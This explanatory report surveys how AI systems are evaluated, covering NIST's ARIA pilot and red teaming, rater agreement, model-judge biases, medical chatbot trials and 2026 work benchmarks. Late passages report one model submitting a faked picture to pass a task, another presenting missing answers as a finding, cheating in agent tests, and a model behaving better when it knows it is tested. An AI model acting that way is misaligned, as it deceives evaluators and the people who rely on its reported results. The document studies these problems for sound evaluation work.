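*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) uses television spoilers, which hurt nobody if revealed, to stand in for information that a system must protect, such as details of dangerous biological materials. Meal planning stands in for systems that work less well for some groups of people, and travel planning for false statements made with confidence. NIST will not run tests with real personal data, but it can test whether a chatbot withholds information about fictional characters. People can try to get spoilers out of a chatbot in the same ways they would try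 to get protected information.

An application could break a rule by releasing forbidden content or by withholding permitted content. It therefore could not pass by refusing everything.

The pilot's weak point is that it uses stand-ins to draw conclusions about real risks. Developers train models to refuse help with biological weapons, but few train them to withhold the plot of *Friends*, so a chatbot that reveals an ending may still withhold more dangerous information reliably. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to check in each round of testing how well the stand-ins approximate the real risks. Without evidence that they do, the results apply only to the spoiler, meal and trip tasks that were tested.

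### How NIST built the scores

NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application does not do its job properly.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (travel) | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B (TV spoilers) | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
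| C (meals) | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST calculated the scores. Human raters, working under instructions, read the conversations and answered set questions about them. The red teamers and field testers answered questionnaires. NIST converted every answer to the 0-to-10 scale, combined the answers to each question, and then combined those results into one score from the raters and one from the testers. For application A's red teaming, these were 3.52 and 2.24, which average 2.88. The fixed-prompt score comes from the raters alone because nobody filled in a questionnaire for that test. The overall score is the highest of the scores for fixed prompts, red teaming and field testing.

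Each application did worst on a different kind of test. At face value, a company that relied on any one kind would have missed the largest problem in two applications out of three. The published figures are too fragile to carry that conclusion, though, as application B illustrates. Its field-testing score averages 3.58 from the raters and 5.00 from the users. The 5.00 is the median of five questionnaire scores:

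| What users were asked about | Score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.00 |
| Completeness | 5.00 |
| Satisfaction | 5.00 |
| Accuracy | 1.67 |
| Whether it revealed spoilers | 0.00 |

The mean of the five is 3.33. If NIST had used it, the field-testing score would have been 3.46, below the 3.55 for red teaming. The separate answers are more informative than the total. Users were lukewarm about how helpful and complete the chatbot was, but they did not think it had spoiled anything. Someone who hasn't seen a series may not recognise a spoiler, however. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, calls a single number "often insufficient" for systems this complex.

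The raters' scores have a different problem. Raters answered five questions for all three kinds of test, but for red teaming and field testing they also answered others, such as whether replies contained superfluous information. Under the programme's design, they answered most of these extra questions only for conversations in which the application had broken a rule. On superfluous information, all three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming and either 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. Three applications doing different tasks are unlikely to match so closely, so these scores probably reflect the rating procedure more than the applications. Averaging only the five shared questions gives a fairer comparison:

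| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (travel) | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| B (TV spoilers) | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| C (meals) | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

Every application now scores higher in red teaming than in field testing, as expected if hostile users provoke more failures than ordinary ones. Only application C still stands out, because it did so badly on the fixed prompts.

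Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for C's result. Users may have missed faults that the raters noticed, the model may respond poorly to single scripted messages, or the prompts may not resemble what people ask. The first cannot fully explain the result, because the raters gave the users' conversations 2.84 on the same questions. Chance could also explain it. Greenberg and colleagues note that C's high scores come from small samples, and because the overall score is the highest of three, one small, noisy test can determine it.

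### What a small pilot can support

NIST warns that comparisons between the applications are not meaningful, so the scores are not evidence that application A is safer than application C. Each application did a different task, and avoiding an allergen may be harder than finding a train to Baltimore. Greenberg and colleagues add that the scores do not yet account for measurement uncertainty.

The pilot also had only 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Even if none of the 19 had met a serious failure, the true rate could have been as high as about 15%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The pilot does show that an institute can run all three tests on one application and have the same raters judge the conversations.

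NIST did not intend the scores for certification or oversight, according to its *ARIA Program Overview*. It has since developed the method further and, in September 2026, published a planning manual for such evaluations.

### Human raters and 508 conversations

Seven people rated 508 conversations for the pilot. Schwartz and colleagues required raters to pass a quality test first, and gave them reference material because they needed to know the plot to spot a spoiler. Raters had to judge only what was in the conversation, without guessing at anyone's intentions. They were not told which kind of test each conversation came from, although an attack is often easy to recognise.

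Four of the raters decided whether the application had broken a rule. The first column of the table counts individual ratings, and a conversation could receive more than one.

| Did the application break a rule? | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | none listed |
| Rater's earlier answer ruled the question out | 223 | none listed |

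In 111 of the 741 ratings that reached the question (15%), trained raters who had the facts could not decide whether a rule had been broken. The tax calculator's four test cases left no such uncertainty. The rate of broken rules is 25% if the undecided ratings count as "no" and 40% if they count as "yes".

Calibration means bringing raters to a shared understanding of the instructions. In Schwartz and colleagues' design, raters met regularly to discuss hard cases and settled discrepancies by consensus in a formal review. If they could not agree, NIST would record their different answers separately instead of taking a majority vote.

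Among the ratings that gave a definite answer, the share of "yes" fell from 29% before calibration to 18% after. There are only 267 calibrated decisions, so the two columns may not cover the same conversations, and the drop does not prove that the raters were too strict at first.

### Cohen's kappa

Before relying on human ratings, a tester needs to know whether two raters would give the same answer. The percentage of agreement is a poor guide, because two people who both say "no" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

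kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters read 100 of the shop chatbot's conversations and each marks 25 as breaking a rule.

| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: yes | 15 | 10 |
| First rater: no | 10 | 65 |

They agree on 80 conversations. If each had said "yes" to a random quarter, both would have said "yes" to 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the conversations and "no" to 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25%, so chance alone would produce 62.5% agreement.

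kappa = (0.80 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) = 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call values from about 0.6 to 0.8 substantial agreement, though that label is a convention.

The correction matters most when violations are rare. If each rater marks 10 conversations as violations, with no overlap, they still agree on the other 80. The agreement rate is again 80%, but kappa is −0.11.

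### When disagreement is a mistake

A low kappa can have several causes, which need different remedies. If one rater missed a line in which the chatbot named the murderer, a second look will correct the error. If the instructions are vague, careful raters may still disagree. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), two people scored 180 conversations, and one dispute was over whether a model had "confirmed" its plan with the user. They agreed that confirming requires the model to stop and wait for an answer, tightened this and two other definitions, and scored all 180 conversations again.

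Raters may agree more on conversations they have already discussed than on new ones. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters instead practiced on five recorded sessions, scoring them separately and then discussing their differences, before they scored the main set of 209.

Other disagreements are real differences of view. Readers may differ on whether an apology sounds sincere or a meal plan is helpful. Schwartz and colleagues point out that people's ideas of "helpful" and "harmful" vary with their circumstances, culture and aims. If 30 of 100 customers find the shop's apology cold, a majority vote would record it as acceptable and leave out those 30 objections. Training the raters to agree would lose the same information before they gave their ratings.

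Asking the same raters again some weeks later can help distinguish the causes of disagreement. Raters who change their minds at random are adding noise. If the same raters object each time and can explain why, the shop should report the split. This applies to matters of taste and values, but not to factual questions such as whether a recipe contains nuts, which have a right answer even if many raters get it wrong.

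### Checking a model judge against people

NIST used only human scorers. Many developers save time by using a model as the judge and comparing a sample of its scores with human scores.

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) had three experts separately mark the same 100 runs of a benchmark in which agents use phone apps and read images. The experts marked each run as passed or failed, and the average kappa between pairs was 0.78. The researchers then compared four model judges with the experts' majority verdict.

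| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed | Share of all runs it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.71 | 4% | 27% | 34% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 87% | 0.74 | 18% | 7% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 16% | 16% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 4% | 41% | 28% |

The experts passed 44% of the runs. Claude and Qwen agreed with them about equally often, but Claude passed too few runs (34%) and Qwen too many (51%). A good kappa therefore does not guarantee an accurate success rate.

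Ma and colleagues chose Claude as their main judge because it rarely marked a failed task as a success, and they treat its scores as a lower bound. Claude's scores put the best agent's success rate at 48.8%. If the error rates in the table hold for that agent, the true rate would be about 65%. Applying the same correction to the scores from Gemini and Qwen gives 55% and 54%. The headline finding that even the best agent completes fewer than half the tasks may therefore result from Claude's strictness.

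A second judge in the same benchmark checked whether the simulated user had behaved sensibly. It agreed with a human rater 77% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.14. The human had passed 90 of the 100 cases, so a judge that passed every case would have reached 90% agreement. This judge caught four of the ten cases the human had failed.

### Biases that a judge brings

*MARO* (2026) summarises research on biases in model judges. These judges tend to favour an answer because of its length or its position in a pair, and they can favour their own output. Labels and other background details in the prompt also shift their verdicts, though the judge usually does not mention this influence. A tester can detect position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. The other biases are harder to isolate. For instance, a longer answer is sometimes better, so testing for length bias requires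 pairs that differ in length but not in quality.

A judge's errors can also depend on which agent it is judging. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that one judge, built on GPT-4o, accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs depending on the agent. Judges tended to accept more failures from stronger agents. They also accepted more failures on tasks that other agents had solved, and neither pattern establishes what misled them. As with attack success rates, these uneven errors can make two equally good agents score differently. Whatever the cause, a judge's error rate measured on one agent may not hold for a newer one.

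### Separating the judge's variation from the agent's

A score can change between repetitions because the agent did something different or because the judge scored the same output differently. A tester can separate the two by rerunning the judge on saved outputs and comparing the spread of those scores with the spread across complete new runs.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that generating new answers added 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as judging the same answers again. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which rates model-built web pages on a scale like that used for chess players, found a smaller gap for Claude Opus 4.7, whose rating had a standard deviation of 10.4 points across new pages and 8.5 across repeated judgements of one page. For another model, repeated judging caused more variation than new pages did.

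Ma and colleagues' results show how hard this is to measure with few repetitions. The standard deviation of Kimi 2.6's success rate was 0.70 points over three complete reruns and 0.79 points over three repeated judgements of the same runs. Complete reruns include the judge's variation, so their true spread cannot be smaller than that of the repeated judgements. Three repetitions are too few to estimate either spread well.

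Changing the judge usually shifts scores much more than rerunning the same one. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the variance between judges was about 13 times the variance between two runs of one judge. For a set of open-ended questions run with standard settings, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance in the total benchmark score to constant differences in the judges' leniency.

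These differences add a term to Miller's formula for the variance of a score. With n questions, K runs of each, and J judges who all score everything:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ n + variance between judges ÷ J

Asking more questions does not reduce the last term. Suppose the shop has a model judge score the answers to its 500 questions, and leniency varies between judges with a standard deviation of five points. The margin of error grows from 3.5 points to 10.4. Increasing the number of questions to 5,000 only reduces it to 9.9, but using three different judges on the original 500 reduces it to 6.7.

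If the shop only wants to know whether a new version of the chatbot is better than the old one, it can use the same judge for both, and a constant leniency will cancel out. It then has to keep the same version of the judge or rescore the old outputs with the new version, since an update to the judge could otherwise look like a change in the chatbot. Averaging several judges doesn't remove any bias they share. If all three score long answers too high, the shop will need human ratings to find out.

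## A medical chatbot trial: good answers alone, poor results with users

NIST's field testers used the applications freely, but nobody attempted the same tasks without one, so the pilot could not show whether the applications helped. A randomised trial can show this because researchers assign people by chance to work with or without the system. The groups otherwise differ only by luck, so a gap in their results that is too large for luck must come from the system. An A/B test is also a randomised trial, but OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update measured whether people liked the replies, not whether they made better decisions.

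*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The team, mostly at the University of Oxford, ran the trial between August and October 2024, released a preprint in 2025 and published the final version in Nature Medicine in February 2026. The trial used GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, so its scores are for models that are now old.

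### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems, such as a persistent headache, and included some irrelevant details. They revised each scenario until they agreed on which of five next steps was best: self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Their combined lists became the answer key for the conditions.

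The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to one of the three chatbots or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. For each one, they chose a next step and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it. Each group produced 600 responses.

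| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The paper's abstract describes people with chatbots as "no better than the control group", but they were clearly worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high, so if the chatbot groups averaged 33%, the control group would have averaged about 46%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the next step, where about 43% of all responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing.

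Uneven dropout can bias a comparison between randomly assigned groups. In this trial, between 20 and 30 people dropped out of each group after starting, so dropout is unlikely to explain the result.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it included one condition from the answer key, and wrong guesses were not penalized, so a longer list was more likely to be marked correct. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked the same question may well name more. When choosing the next step, participants and models could each give only one answer, and the gap was much smaller, at about 12 points or slightly more.

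### Where the right answers were lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see how often each chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

| Model | Alone, with the whole scenario | In conversation with a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the success rate was 26 points lower for the chatbot's suggestions in conversation than for the chatbot alone, and at least another 34 points lower for the person's final answer. Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, but the margins of error in the second column are about six points, so that reversal could be due to chance.

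To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the chatbot needed. One person with the gallstones scenario, for example, did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of the 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 36% to 70%.

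The chatbots also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. One recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to a user in Britain.

In the most serious case, two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, only the person who got the right advice had written that the headache came on "suddenly". Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between very similar messages, but the difference is important because sudden onset is a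 classic warning sign, and a doctor would have asked the other person about it.

Even when a chatbot named the right condition, people often failed to pick it out. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions people gave in their answers, 38.7% were right, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Two people explained their choice by treating the chatbot as if it were human, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others managed to redirect a conversation after the chatbot had misread their symptoms.

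### Exam questions and simulated patients

Before releasing a medical model, developers usually test it on exam questions. Bean and colleagues chose 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models generally passed, but their scores barely predicted how well their users did on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

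Some of this mismatch is noise. Only six questions concerned tinnitus, for instance, so one answer could move that score by 17 points. But noise alone would not make exam scores higher than users' results in 56 of 60 comparisons.

Simulated patients are a more realistic alternative. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right next step 57.3% of the time, well above the results for people. They were also too uniform, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right next step or none did.

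The simulations did not reliably predict which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another at choosing the next step, people scored only two or three points higher. For naming conditions, the researchers found no relationship. A simulated patient has access to the whole scenario and writes clearly, so it probably leaves out less than a person would. The experiment used only one simulator and one set of instructions, and a better simulator might match people's results more closely.

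Some benchmarks, such as τ-bench, use a language model to play the customer. The trial's result shows why the success rate with a simulated user is not an estimate of what people will achieve. Simulated users are still useful for regression tests, because a team can run hundreds of conversations after every change. Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, compares tests with simulated users to drug research, where a treatment can work in a test tube and fail in patients.

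### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Higher exam scores cannot show whether a newer chatbot would help users more. The 2024 models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the whole scenario, so better medical knowledge could add at most about five percentage points. There was more room to improve in the conversations with users. To help people name the right condition, a newer chatbot would mainly have to ask for missing symptoms and make its best suggestion stand out.

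Doctors take a history to find symptoms a patient has not mentioned. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which doctors' diagnoses after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. The paper proposes testing whether a chatbot asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, judges urgency sensibly when it is uncertain, and leaves a useful record for a clinician. Testers can measure all of these without recruiting patients, but users may still make poor decisions even when the chatbot behaves well.

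Newer models show some signs of progress. When researchers sent five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, messages written like a patient's, the models judged urgency correctly 6.4 percentage points more often than under exam rules that discouraged clarifying questions. An exam format can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. But researchers wrote those messages, and real patients may leave out important details.

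Randomised trials of purpose-built chatbots have also begun, including one reported by Li, Li and colleagues (2026) in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*. These trials provide little evidence about the general chatbots that most people consult, and it remains uncertain whether the gap has narrowed for those.

### Mammography screening in Sweden

AI has done better where the user is a trained professional and the input is complete. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, with the software's findings as an aid. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. Patients didn't have to describe symptoms, and the radiologists knew how to judge the software's findings.

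Gommers and colleagues reported the final results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives the detection rates, from which the number of interval cancers can be calculated.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
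|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers (calculated) | about 1.6 | about 1.8 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the 1.4 extra cancers found at screening. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2, or 12%, which was not statistically significant. Some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, but the expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of them were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. False alarms did not increase significantly, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do, which is a benefit even if the extra detections matter less than they seem to.

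### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses an assistant called AI Consult, built on GPT-4o. It reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

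*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compares 39,849 patient visits in which clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or roughly one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

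The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. Because they did not know which group each visit belonged to, random disagreement would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. More concerning, they judged only the written record. Clinicians with the assistant wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping rather than care. OpenAI also funded the study, helped write it and selected the raters.

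As in Oxford, people did not always use good suggestions. During the first month, clinicians with the assistant left red alerts unresolved almost as often as the control group, who could not see them. Penda then coached its staff, showed them how they compared with colleagues, and made the assistant faster. By the end, about 20% of visits with the assistant had an unresolved red alert, compared with 40% in the control group. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the assistant in the first month and 13% lower afterwards, although the model did not change.

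Korom and colleagues found no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later, but reached fewer than 40% of them. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed up nearly all of the 9,691 patients in a second trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it.

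After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the result because the trial had only 103 clinicians across 16 clinics, and by chance the AI and control groups were unevenly distributed among them. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the control group.

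Expert reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the assistant. The trial's results are therefore consistent with a modest benefit to patients but make a large one unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, and they estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

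The trial measures the assistant's average effect across thousands of mostly routine visits, and an average can also hide real successes in individual cases. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the assistant helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

### When the model changes before the results appear

The Oxford trial appeared in Nature Medicine in the same month that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The second Kenyan trial, which also tested GPT-4o, followed in June. Agweyu and colleagues call their results "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability".

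Mammography software changes too. MASAI used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1 on stored scans from Norway. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Under MASAI's rules, the update would send more of the cancers to two radiologists. A comparison on stored scans can detect this change within weeks, but it cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores. A new trial could, but it would have to wait for interval cancers to appear.

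A trial with written scenarios is much easier to repeat. The Oxford team paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. Detecting a rise from 34% to 44% in the share of people who name a relevant condition would take about 370 responses per group, if the responses were independent. A developer could afford that for every major model, although staff time would add to the cost. But the original scenarios are now public and newer models may have been trained on them, so a repeat would need new scenarios alongside the old ones.

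## Benchmark scores and real work in 2026

In the Oxford trial, models' exam scores barely predicted how well people would do with their help. Benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to the work a model does alone. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this by giving six models tasks of the kind its own staff do. People graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task.

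Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, so a buyer who looked only at the index would not have expected a 17-point gap.

### Tasks from Epoch's own work

Epoch had run the same kind of test in October on slightly older models. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

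The graders used a rubric, a list of the requirements a good piece of work should meet. A score is the share of those requirements that the model's output met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The paper counts a score of 65% as a failed task because a manager would reject the work or send it back. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that the model is 65% of the way to doing the job, since it may have met only the easier requirements.

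Even a model that meets 82% of requirements could fail to complete any task in full. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each of them 82% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time.

In October, the models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and most of their failures were errors of judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Testing whether the code ran would not have caught these errors in design and interpretation. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

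The November results were similar. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre to the standard of a contractor, which is lower than the standard for employees. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Model judges can share this bias, and a model that checks its own draft may leave it unchanged as a result.

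The finding that no model passed any task is weaker than it sounds. Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops the tasks models have mastered will always record few passes. Epoch's test is also small. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, no passes in 11 attempts is compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 24%.

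Scores are also changing quickly. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead at 65%. If the November tasks were equally hard, Anthropic's next model improved by 17 points within weeks, while OpenAI's did not improve.

### Freelance projects judged against a professional's result

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the result a professional produced. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few cost more than $10,000.

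Trained evaluators compare the agent's result with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. A reasonable client would not accept the agent's work.
2. The agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a client would accept it.
3. The agent's work is acceptable and better than the professional's.

The automation rate is the share of projects that receive the second or third verdict. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional, so evaluators now judge the result as a whole.

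Evaluators reportedly agreed more than 94% of the time. In 2025 that was weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because agents failed nearly every project. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time by chance. The same agreement would be much stronger evidence at a success rate of 41%, where chance would produce only about 52% agreement.

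The table combines the original results with July scores from the newsletter Import AI (2026), an intermediate score from the Chinese news site Ifeng, and the latest scores from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Results published | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus (the best at launch) | 2.5% |
| before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
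| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best result rose from about six projects to nearly a hundred in 13 months. The margin of error on the latest score is about six points, so chance cannot explain the rise. Fable 5.2 sets records on benchmarks, but a client would still turn down more than half of its work.

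The improvement came from the test setup as well as from better models. In the July tests, according to Ifeng, a second agent acted as the client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and the other models $50, because its tokens cost more. US export controls interrupted the test, so Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects. It would still have led, with 14.6%, if it had failed the other 22.

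The automation rate counts a small logo and a large architectural model equally. A second measure, autoflation, takes account of price:

autoflation = 1 − (cost of doing every project by the cheapest acceptable method ÷ cost of having people do them all)

Suppose people charge $200 for a logo and $1,800 for an architectural model, and an agent can do only the logo, for $20. The automation rate is 50%, but the total bill falls by only 9%, from $2,000 to $1,820. If agents succeed mainly on cheap projects, 41.3% overstates their share of the money. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, reported that agents in 2025 succeeded mostly at making sounds and images from a simple prompt, along with some report writing and data work. It said they failed at complex editing and at following a precise brief with many steps.

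Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that required talking to the client from the index. Including them could have made the test harder for agents. Back-end programming (work on the parts of a website that users don't see) was excluded too, and agents may do comparatively well at it.

### Why a score may not carry over

Benchmark designers favour tasks that a program can mark, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests. Much office work cannot be marked this way. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a new training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement reported in the recent paper, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The results were easy to measure, but the agents had to decide for themselves what to try.

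A test's questions or answers may also have been in the model's training data, which is called contamination. Suppose a model would normally get 70% of the shop's 500 tax questions right but has memorised the answers to 100 of them. It will score 76%, and no confidence interval will reveal the problem. A programmer who knows the test cases can also write a tax calculator that handles only those cases, but a reviewer could find the stored answers in the code.

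Testers can protect against contamination by keeping questions secret or writing new ones. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private and block websites where parts of some human results appear. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra two new cybersecurity tests because the model might have already seen the software flaws in the older ones. Epoch tested Astra on *Slay the Spire*, a video game that is nearly ten years old and widely discussed online, and on its sequel, released this year. At the hardest setting of the first game, Astra won 17% of its games, while top players win an estimated 85%. At the hardest setting of the sequel, Astra won 35%, while top players win about 95%. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher score does not mean that Astra plays it better. But Mantell and Stewart reasonably infer that Astra's success in the first game did not come only from prior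 knowledge.

Some test items are wrong, as nearly half of τ-bench's airline tasks were, and such items can reward a model that has learned the mistakes in the answer key. Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October and rated three flawed and one verified. Too little information had been published about the other four for a verdict.

A model can also get a good score without doing the work. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of a 3D model. According to Ifeng, evaluators could discover this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. CAISI has published a study of such cheating in tests of agents, and NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* describes how CAISI uses AI tools to search run records for cheating. Reading the records matters because a successful shortcut receives the same score as an honest solution.

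Some models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports a tentative experiment in which one recent model took shortcuts much less often when the instructions described the task as a test. Its predecessor's behavior hardly changed. If such results hold up, a low rate of misconduct in an obvious test is weak evidence of the rate in real work.

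### Volkswagen's emissions software

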